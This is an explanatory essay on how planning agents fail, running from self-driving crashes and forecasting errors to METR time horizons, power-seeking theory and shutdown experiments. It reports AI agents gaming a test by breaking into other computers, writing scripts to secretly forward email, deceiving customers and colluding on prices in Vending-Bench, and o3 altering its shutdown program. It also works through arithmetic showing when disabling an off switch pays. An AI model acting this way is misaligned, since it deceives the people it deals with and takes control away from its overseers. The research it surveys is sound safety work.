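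The UN panel's brief, quoted by Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes mistakes caused by incompetence, which better systems make less often, from the consistent pursuit of a bad objective, which better planning can make worse. Unlike a bug in a payroll program, which doesn't get more dangerous when the computer gets faster, a gap in a planner's objective may become more dangerous as the planner improves, because a stronger search can find more ways to use it.

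Commentators disagree about whether the agents had goals of their own. The panel's brief describes cheating on the test as a goal that the developers had not assigned. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues instead that the agents broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly, so responsibility lies with the people who set it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the August reports, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that the AI was in a sense only doing what it was told, but replies that misalignment was always going to look like that. The disagreement affects who should answer for the damage. It matters less to an engineer, who has to deal with an objective that is met by passing the test and not by doing the intended work.

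Corrections can also have side effects, as the van's did. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

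Even a large reduction in the rate also doesn't remove the problem when a company runs many agents. With a hundredfold reduction, about 12 of the 1,200 agents on the board in July would still have taken part, and a single agent had been enough to start the board.

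## When the agent's predictions are wrong

A planner with the right objective can still choose a harmful plan, because it compares predicted outcomes, not real ones. Suppose the courier company has corrected its van's objective, which is now to arrive as soon as it can without endangering anyone. The van still has to estimate how long each route will take and what the people along it will do. Errors in these estimates do more damage in a planner than in a program that only reports them, because the planner chooses the plan with the best estimate, which may be the best only because of an error.

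### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose the van compares ten routes that all truly take 30 minutes. Its forecasts are right on average but have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, so about two thirds of them fall within 4 minutes of the truth. By chance, some routes look faster than 30 minutes and some slower. The van takes the route with the shortest forecast, which averages about 24 minutes, although the trip still takes 30. With 100 such routes, the shortest forecast averages about 20 minutes, and with 1,000 it averages about 17.

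Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when no single forecast is biased. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The option that looks best appears to be worth 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

Real routes are not all equally fast, so the table compares the van's identical routes with those in a town where the true times average 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

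| Routes compared | Best forecast, if every route takes 30 minutes | Best forecast, if true times vary | Average real time of that route, if true times vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.8 | 22.3 | 27.2 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 25.5 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 24.2 |

When the routes' true travel times differ, searching more routes finds a faster one. The van that compares 1,000 routes arrives three minutes earlier than the van that compares ten, but its forecast is off by about 10 minutes instead of 5. That gap is smaller than it would be if all the routes were equally fast, because a route that looks fast is now more likely to be fast. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced some figures from a faulty simulation, confirms that the gap shrinks as the options' true values move apart. Both halves of the table also assume that the forecast errors are independent. Routes that share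 most of their roads share most of their errors, so the gap would be smaller for a real van.

People can get hurt when someone relies on a wrong forecast. A clinic that expects insulin in 17 minutes may not look for another supply. Forecasts of danger can be wrong in the same way. If the van looks for the route with the lowest predicted chance of hitting someone, it will tend to find one whose danger it has underestimated. Capping the permitted chance of a collision doesn't remove this problem if the van tests thousands of plans against the cap.

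Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, and they describe this as "disciplined skepticism". For the van, if both the true times and the errors follow a normal distribution, the adjustment is

adjusted time = 30 + w × (forecast − 30), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true times (3 minutes) and σ that of the forecast's error. Suppose the van has driven a main road hundreds of times, so that σ is 1, and forecasts 25 minutes for it. Then w is 0.9 and the adjusted time is 25.5. It has hardly ever driven a certain back road, so σ is 4, and it forecasts 20 minutes. Here w is only 0.36 and the adjusted time is 26.4. Without the adjustment the van takes the back road, and with it the main road, which is the better bet.

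The adjustment works only if the designer knows roughly how wrong the forecasts tend to be. This is hardest to know for situations the van has never been in.

### How errors grow along a plan

A car also has to predict how the scene around it will develop. World models that learn from data usually predict one short step ahead, then predict the next step from that result. Errors therefore carry over from each step to the next, and each step adds more.

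Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the factor by which a step can stretch an error that is already there. After H steps the error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε × (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

When L is greater than 1, this is roughly εLᴴ/(L − 1) for long plans. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction to the field, gives this form. Suppose a model predicts a cyclist's position a tenth of a second at a time and is off by up to 10 centimetres at each step.

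| Stretching factor L | Largest error after 1 second | Largest error after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 m | 1.8 m |
| 1 | 1 m | 5 m |
| 1.05 | 1.3 m | 21 m |

An L below 1 describes a situation that corrects itself, such as a cyclist who drifts and then steers back to the middle of the lane. An L above 1 describes a situation in which small differences grow. For example, one cyclist may get through the lights while another a metre behind has to stop. The choice of L hardly matters for a prediction one second ahead, but it determines whether a prediction five seconds ahead is useful.

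Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction errors compound in simulated and real systems, varying the system, the data and the training method. The system's own dynamics most strongly influenced how large the errors became and how they grew. This suggests that better training can reduce the errors only so far when the system itself magnifies small differences.

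Better training does help, though. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) proposes penalising the model's errors over several steps, instead of only one step ahead as is usual, and describes this as especially useful when measurements of the current state are noisy. Replanning also helps, because it discards the accumulated errors. But a car that needs two seconds to stop still has to predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, however often it replans.

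### When the search finds the model's mistakes

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a world model from experience and then improves its behaviour by trying things out inside the model, which takes far fewer resources than trying them in the world. This makes the optimizer's curse worse. Suppose the van's records contain no trips across a certain pedestrian square. The model will still predict a speed there, but the prediction will be little better than a guess. Across a whole town, the model makes thousands of such guesses. Some are far too optimistic, and a thorough search will find them. The planner therefore tends to choose places where the model predicts badly over roads where it predicts well. Players have beaten strong Go programs with unusual moves for a related reason.

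*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) repeats the term "hallucinating value", which researchers have used for planners that assign a high value to plans that would never succeed in reality.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual remedies. One is to keep the imagined sequences short, which limits how far errors grow but also how far ahead the planner can look. Another is to train several models separately and compare their predictions. If five models all predict that the main road takes between 11 and 13 minutes, the planner can rely on them. If their predictions for the square range from 4 to 30 minutes, the training data probably don't cover it, and the planner can avoid the square or add a penalty. Comparing models fails when they are all wrong in the same way, which is quite possible if they learned from the same records.

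These remedies have reduced the problem but not solved it. The roadmap, published in July 2026, still treats compounding error as a main weakness of current models, especially when objects touch each other, because a few centimetres can determine whether anything happens. It proposes judging a model less by how well it predicts the next step than by whether its errors stay limited and its confidence stays accurate as far ahead as the planner has to look.

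### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The sensors did not fail, and according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), they detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph and was more than 100 metres away.

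The software labeled each object it detected, then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal associated with the label. For example, a vehicle in a lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Plan |
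|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | drive on |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | drive on |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | drive on |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | drive on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | changes several times between vehicle and unknown object | changes between stationary and along the next lane | drive on |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | drive on |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | drive on |
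| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | steer round it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | hold back for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sound an alarm and slow gradually |

All this time the woman was crossing towards the car's lane, but none of the software's predictions before the last second and a half put her in it. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways, and when a label lasted for a moment, it assumed that she would follow the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as she was.

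The car replanned throughout, but this didn't protect against a prediction that was wrong in the same way each time. Even a late correct prediction would have helped. The car was about 50 metres away when its software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, it would have needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the braking limits Uber had set.

By the time the software recognised the danger, it could no longer avoid her within those limits. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in any emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not warn the operator when the second began. Uber said the software produced false alarms and, without the delay, might have braked or swerved violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if this could still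 prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown, and it was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes. The software's bad predictions also matter here, because they were why Uber relied on the operator and introduced the one-second pause. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

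After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the pause. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, it labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied. The result is good evidence that the fault could be repaired, but it doesn't show how the new software would respond to people in other situations that nobody had anticipated.

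### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two reports, and his assessment of the car is harsher than those in the reports. He is independent of Cruise but had to work from the reports it paid for.

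The woman was crossing against the signal and had walked through the Cruise car's lane into the next one, where oncoming traffic made her stop. A Nissan in that lane hit her without braking. The Cruise car had tracked her correctly for more than half a minute. About five seconds before the Cruise car struck her, its predictions of her path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision between the two. But the planner only checked whether either of them would get in the car's way, and did not account for them hitting each other.

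The Nissan threw her into the Cruise car's lane. By then the software was losing track of her and could no longer identify her consistently. It braked only because something was in the road ahead. The brakes had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph. One of its front wheels ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the edge of the road after certain less severe collisions, including this type of side impact. The woman was so close to the bumper that the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software located her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car still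 needed to pull over.

The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The car stopped again because her body made a wheel slip and the software misclassified this as a mechanical fault. Koopman, drawing on Quinn Emanuel's report, writes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

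The car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped position that makes a further crash less likely. The goal was sensible, because a car stopped in traffic endangers others, and the plan was reasonable for the situation the software had predicted, in which nobody was underneath. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the condition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk, and he argues that the car should at least have waited for its remote staff before moving. It was already dragging her when they connected to it.

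Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent concludes that the car may not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. Koopman replies that, by Exponent's own figures, the car could have stopped in time. That is true, but only if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, at the moment she landed in its lane, which leaves no time to recognise her. His better argument is that the car had tracked her into the path of a moving Nissan and drove on at about the same speed even after the Nissan hit her. Exponent and Koopman agree about the dragging. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without looking.

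It is unclear whether planning itself caused either crash. Cruise's software decided to pull over by a fixed rule, as a reflex agent would, and needed a planner only for the path to the kerb. Uber's one-second pause was also a fixed rule. In each crash, the rules and the planner relied on a wrong picture of the scene, and a simple emergency-braking system with the same picture would have made the same mistake. Planning added a new action based on that picture, and that action caused some of the harm to the woman under the Cruise car.

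### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent evidence about driverless cars comes from taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, began examining reports that these taxis were passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

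Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles that December to update their software, and said it had already finished installing the update in November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the installation. Waymo says that it has improved its cars' behaviour a great deal and has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is also investigating. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, which led to further inquiries.

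Closed roads have been another recurring problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that a ramp was closed. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after a series of such incidents, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the US. It then filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet. The closed lanes led to no collisions or injuries, but the other recall followed a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had been following an officer's directions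 when something briefly obstructed the officer.

A recall describes what a car did, so an outsider usually can't tell whether detection, prediction or planning failed. Still, if the car at the intersection went ahead because its sensors no longer detected the officer, the collision resembles the Cruise case. The school-bus incidents also show how hard it is to confirm a repair. Waymo's engineers believed they had fixed the fault, and doubts arose only after months of driving among real buses.

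### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash much less often than human drivers do. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems, summarises the main comparisons. One study found that over 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. A later study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that, of eleven crash types, the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

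Insurance claims are a check that depends less on who reports a crash and how. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than for human drivers in general. Part of this difference could come from Waymo's cars being newer than most, so the study also compared them with recent models that have modern driver-assistance systems. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

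Waymo employees worked on these studies, all of which cover only Waymo. The largest covers 57 million miles, while Waymo had passed 200 million by February 2026. But the crash reports and insurance claims give consistent results, and the differences are too large for small changes in method to explain. On the kinds of road studied, a Waymo car is very probably less likely to injure someone than a typical human driver is.

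The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 200 million miles of average human driving would lead to only two or three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. The figures are also weak evidence about rare situations. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before the crash in San Francisco, by its own account without injuring a pedestrian. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, so the 19 violations that the Austin school district documented would not raise the rate unless a car hit someone.

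## How far ahead agents plan, and why that can set them against human control

The cars in those crashes planned only a few seconds ahead. Companies now give language-model agents work that would take a person hours or days, so there are more chances for a wrong prediction to spoil the plan. A longer plan may also extend to the moment when somebody wants to stop the agent. Whether this sets an agent against human control depends partly on how far ahead it plans, which is hard to measure.

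### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled programmers to do the tasks, runs the agent six times on each one, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time.

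By this measure, GPT-4 could do tasks of about 4 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 tasks of about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the length of tasks AI could do had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

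The latest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could do nearly every task in the test, so few remained to show where it fails. METR also had little data on how long the longest tasks take people. In the version of the test it introduced in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

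In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present it as evidence about how much AI could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

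### A long task is not the same as a long plan

METR warns that a 12-hour time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The time horizon also doesn't measure the agent's planning horizon, although the two are easily confused. An agent could finish a 12-hour programming task by repairing one error after another, without ever looking more than a few steps ahead.

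Such an agent would still need to be very reliable. If a 12-hour task consists of 144 five-minute steps and any mistake ruins it, the agent would have to get each step right 99.5% of the time to succeed half the time. Real agents can recover from mistakes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. Much of the progress therefore seems to be in replanning.

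Equal multiples of task length do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

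METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR as saying that the tasks also involve no other agents, rarely require using a limited resource sparingly, and seldom penalize mistakes. METR (2026) adds that its tasks leave out collaboration, which most work that takes people months requires. Results from software may not carry over to other fields either. METR found similar exponential trends across fields but very different absolute horizons.

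Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with records that OpenAI and Google have published of their own staff's use of AI. Agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long a capable newcomer would take, and somebody who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. But Naam finds that horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, more than this difference alone can explain.

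The internal records are probably the better guide for a company deciding whether to hand over a week's work, since an agent that fails half its long tasks is a poor substitute for an employee. The benchmark is more useful to somebody worried about harm, because a harmful plan may need to succeed only once.

### Planning puzzles

Other tests have the model write a plan and then check whether it works. PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses small STRIPS-style worlds, such as a table of blocks that the model must restack in a given order, one block at a time. The "mystery" version keeps the same rules but replaces the words with unrelated ones, so a model can't rely on having read about blocks. In 2024 Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems but only 52.8% of the mystery ones. Earlier language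 models had solved fewer than 5% of the mystery problems.

Newer models do much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four sets of PlanBench problems, including the mystery blocks. Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% without help. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% alone and 91.6% in a hybrid design that passed each problem to a conventional planning program. The hybrid was particularly effective with smaller models.

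PlanBench gives the model every rule and possible action. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) withholds some information, includes faulty or irrelevant tools, and sets some impossible tasks. Of the 12 models it covers, the newer commercial ones plan best over long tasks, while the open-source ones are easily misled by bad tools and often fail to handle impossible tasks. Handling impossible tasks matters for safety because such tasks came before much of the trouble at OpenAI.

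A single score also doesn't show what went wrong. *PlanningBench* (2026) scores both the whole plan and the share of requirements it meets, because models often understand a task yet produce a plan whose parts contradict each other. For example, a delivery plan might list every address correctly but require the van to be in two places at noon. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests small models on 1,040 problems covering eight skills, such as judging whether an action is currently possible and whether a state can ever be reached. It argues that the results reflect two distinct abilities, so a model might be strong in one and weak in the other.

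All these tests evaluate a plan for a goal the tester supplied, so they don't show whether a model would plan that far ahead when nobody asked it to.

### Running a business for a simulated year

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs that Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, comes closer to open-ended work. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. None of these jobs is difficult, but the agent has to keep doing them for months of simulated time.

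The best model in the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200, against $844 for the one person who tried. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Runs typically failed because the model misjudged when a delivery would arrive and then did not recover. One agent came to believe that the daily fee was a crime and tried to report it. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the model running out of room for earlier text, so a larger memory alone would not have prevented them.

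A second version covers a full year. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average, far below the roughly $63,000 the company thought a good strategy could earn. The instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which left out fair treatment of customers just as the courier's journey time left out the school. The model promised a customer a refund and never paid it, misled suppliers about its other orders and, in a version with several competing machines, arranged with its rivals to keep prices high.

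Vending-Bench measures whether an agent can keep pursuing an objective. It is weaker evidence of how far ahead an agent plans, because an agent that restocked each morning by a simple rule might do quite well. The customers and suppliers are also simulated, and some models may have behaved differently because they noticed this.

### Evidence of look-ahead inside networks

Researchers can also look inside a network for signs of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Although the model writes one word at a time, it picked out a possible rhyme in advance. Internal features that stand for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those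 features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero that picks a move without search. They could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from the network's internal activity on difficult positions. Bush and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in world model or search procedure, but they found that it represented the routes along which it would later push the boxes. They made it follow a different route by changing those representations.

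These experiments are stronger evidence of planning than a model's written plan, because the researchers changed the internal plan and the behaviour changed with it. They also mean that an inspector who finds no search procedure in a program can't conclude that it is a reflex agent. But the plans covered only one line of verse or a few moves in a game, so the experiments are not evidence of hidden plans that last for days.

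### The agent that will be switched off

Suppose an agent's objective counts only points. It earns 1 point at every step, and its owner will switch it off after 10 steps. The agent could prevent this by spending its first 5 steps disabling the switch, during which it would earn nothing.

If the agent plans over 12 steps, it earns 10 points by leaving the switch alone and 7 by disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. If it plans over 100 steps, leaving the switch alone still earns 10 points but disabling it earns 95, so it disables the switch. The break-even horizon is 15 steps, where both choices earn 10. The agent has the same objective and options at every horizon, and its objective does not include survival.

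If the agent discounts later rewards instead of ignoring those after a fixed step, its decision reverses as the discount factor γ rises from 0.90 to 0.92.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.92 | 12.5 steps | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.6 | 95.1 |

An agent that plans far enough ahead can still gain by trying to disable its off switch, even when a better lock makes success unlikely. Suppose the attempt works only one time in ten, and otherwise the owner switches the agent off after 10 steps. Trying uses up 5 points, so a failed attempt leaves the agent with 5 instead of 10. Over 100 steps, the expected total from trying is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 5 = 14 points, still more than 10. The lock raises the break-even horizon from 15 steps to 60. A large penalty for failed attempts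 would make the lock more effective, but someone would have to include that penalty in the objective.

The example depends on several things besides the horizon. The agent's world model has to represent the switch, and its possible actions have to include disabling it. The courier's A* planner represents only junctions and roads, so it could not plan against its owner however far ahead it looked. The agent also has to keep earning points by running. A van whose goal is to deliver one parcel gains nothing by running after the delivery, though it might gain from preventing a shutdown before then. If the owner meant to replace the agent with another that would earn the same points, and the objective counted those points, disabling the switch would only waste 5 steps.

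### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with many other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged unless their designers deliberately prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which lists five such goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A chess program and a charity have little in common, but more money could help either one, and both would achieve less if someone shut them down.

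According to Bostrom, intelligence places almost no limit on what an agent's final goal may be, so a very capable agent need not share human values. If it also seeks resources and resists interference whatever its goal is, people may get in its way even though nobody gave it a hostile objective. The argument is that resources and freedom from interference are useful for most goals. It doesn't show how strongly a particular agent will pursue them, or whether the agent has an easier way to reach its goal.

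Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to make the claim precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their idea is that power means being able to reach good outcomes under many possible objectives. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the most that an agent starting at s can earn under a given reward function, R(s) is the reward for being at s already, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for one step.

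An agent at a fork can go left and be switched off permanently, or go right into a room with three doors, each leading to a different permanent state. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four permanent states, including being switched off, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. An agent that chooses perfectly therefore goes right under three quarters of the assignments. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of the room is 0.75 and that of being switched off is 0.5.

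Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose relabelling states can turn everything the agent could reach on the left into part of what it could reach on the right. Then, for any reward function, at least half of the versions obtained by shuffling its rewards among the states make going right at least as good as going left. If the right contains several separate copies of what is on the left, the advantage grows in proportion to the number of copies. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, the limit as γ approaches 1. For these agents, most shuffled versions of a reward function make it best to avoid any single permanent state, such as being off, when the agent has enough alternatives.

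### What the critics accept

The theorem counts possible reward functions, but developers don't pick reward functions at random. Its agents also choose perfectly in a small, fully known world, unlike trained systems. Turner and colleagues stated these limits and wrote that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The count also depends on how the modeller describes the world. If the modeller at the fork treated being switched off in the garage, in the depot and on the street as separate states, and let the agent choose among them, the left would offer as many permanent states as the right, and the right would lose its advantage.

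In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow considers a perfectly rational agent whose desires are random. He finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires and prefer choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources. An agent with random desires might prefer an outcome in which it no longer exists. Gallow concludes that rationality alone gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

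Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. More broadly, he disputes the inference from "power is often useful" to "AI systems are likely to disempower humanity". The theorems alone don't support that inference. The agent at the fork keeps three options open, which falls far short of disempowering humanity.

Two papers answer some of these points. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the tendency does not require the agent to choose perfectly. It holds for many ways of making decisions, provided that adjusting the agent's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes, much as changing the reward does. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that a trained agent ends up with some goal that fits the rewards it received in training, with no reason to favour one fitting goal over another. They proved that such an agent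 is likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation gives it the choice. The weak point is the assumption that no fitting goal is favoured, because training may favour simple goals or goals that people like.

Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) concludes that the claim that AI agents will seek power by default contains some truth but may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, an agent running a delivery van might choose between a larger fuel tank and a permit to enter the city centre. The tank gives it more power if its customers are far away, and the permit gives it more if they are in the centre. This is less of a problem when an agent could gain almost total power, which would help with nearly any goal.

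The theory seems to predict almost nothing about a routing program that an engineer couldn't learn by reading its objective and its list of actions. For a capable agent with broad access and an open-ended objective, it seems to give a reason to expect interference with human control, but not an estimate of how likely that is. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents sought access to other computers just to pass a test, which shows that the planning horizon need not be long. Researchers have proposed several remedies based on the theory, from shorter planning horizons to a ban on the most capable long-term planners.

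### Experiments with shutdown and replacement

Experiments can test whether language models behave in this way. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky AI behaviour, gave a model simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message said that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could let this happen or alter the shutdown program and carry on.

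In an early set of runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when no instruction mentioned allowing it, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Across more than 100,000 runs with 13 models, the rate of interference ranged from almost zero to 97% for one model under one set of instructions. Models resisted more when told they would never run again. They also obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it came from the company running the service than when it came from the user, even though developers generally train models to give the company's instructions priority.

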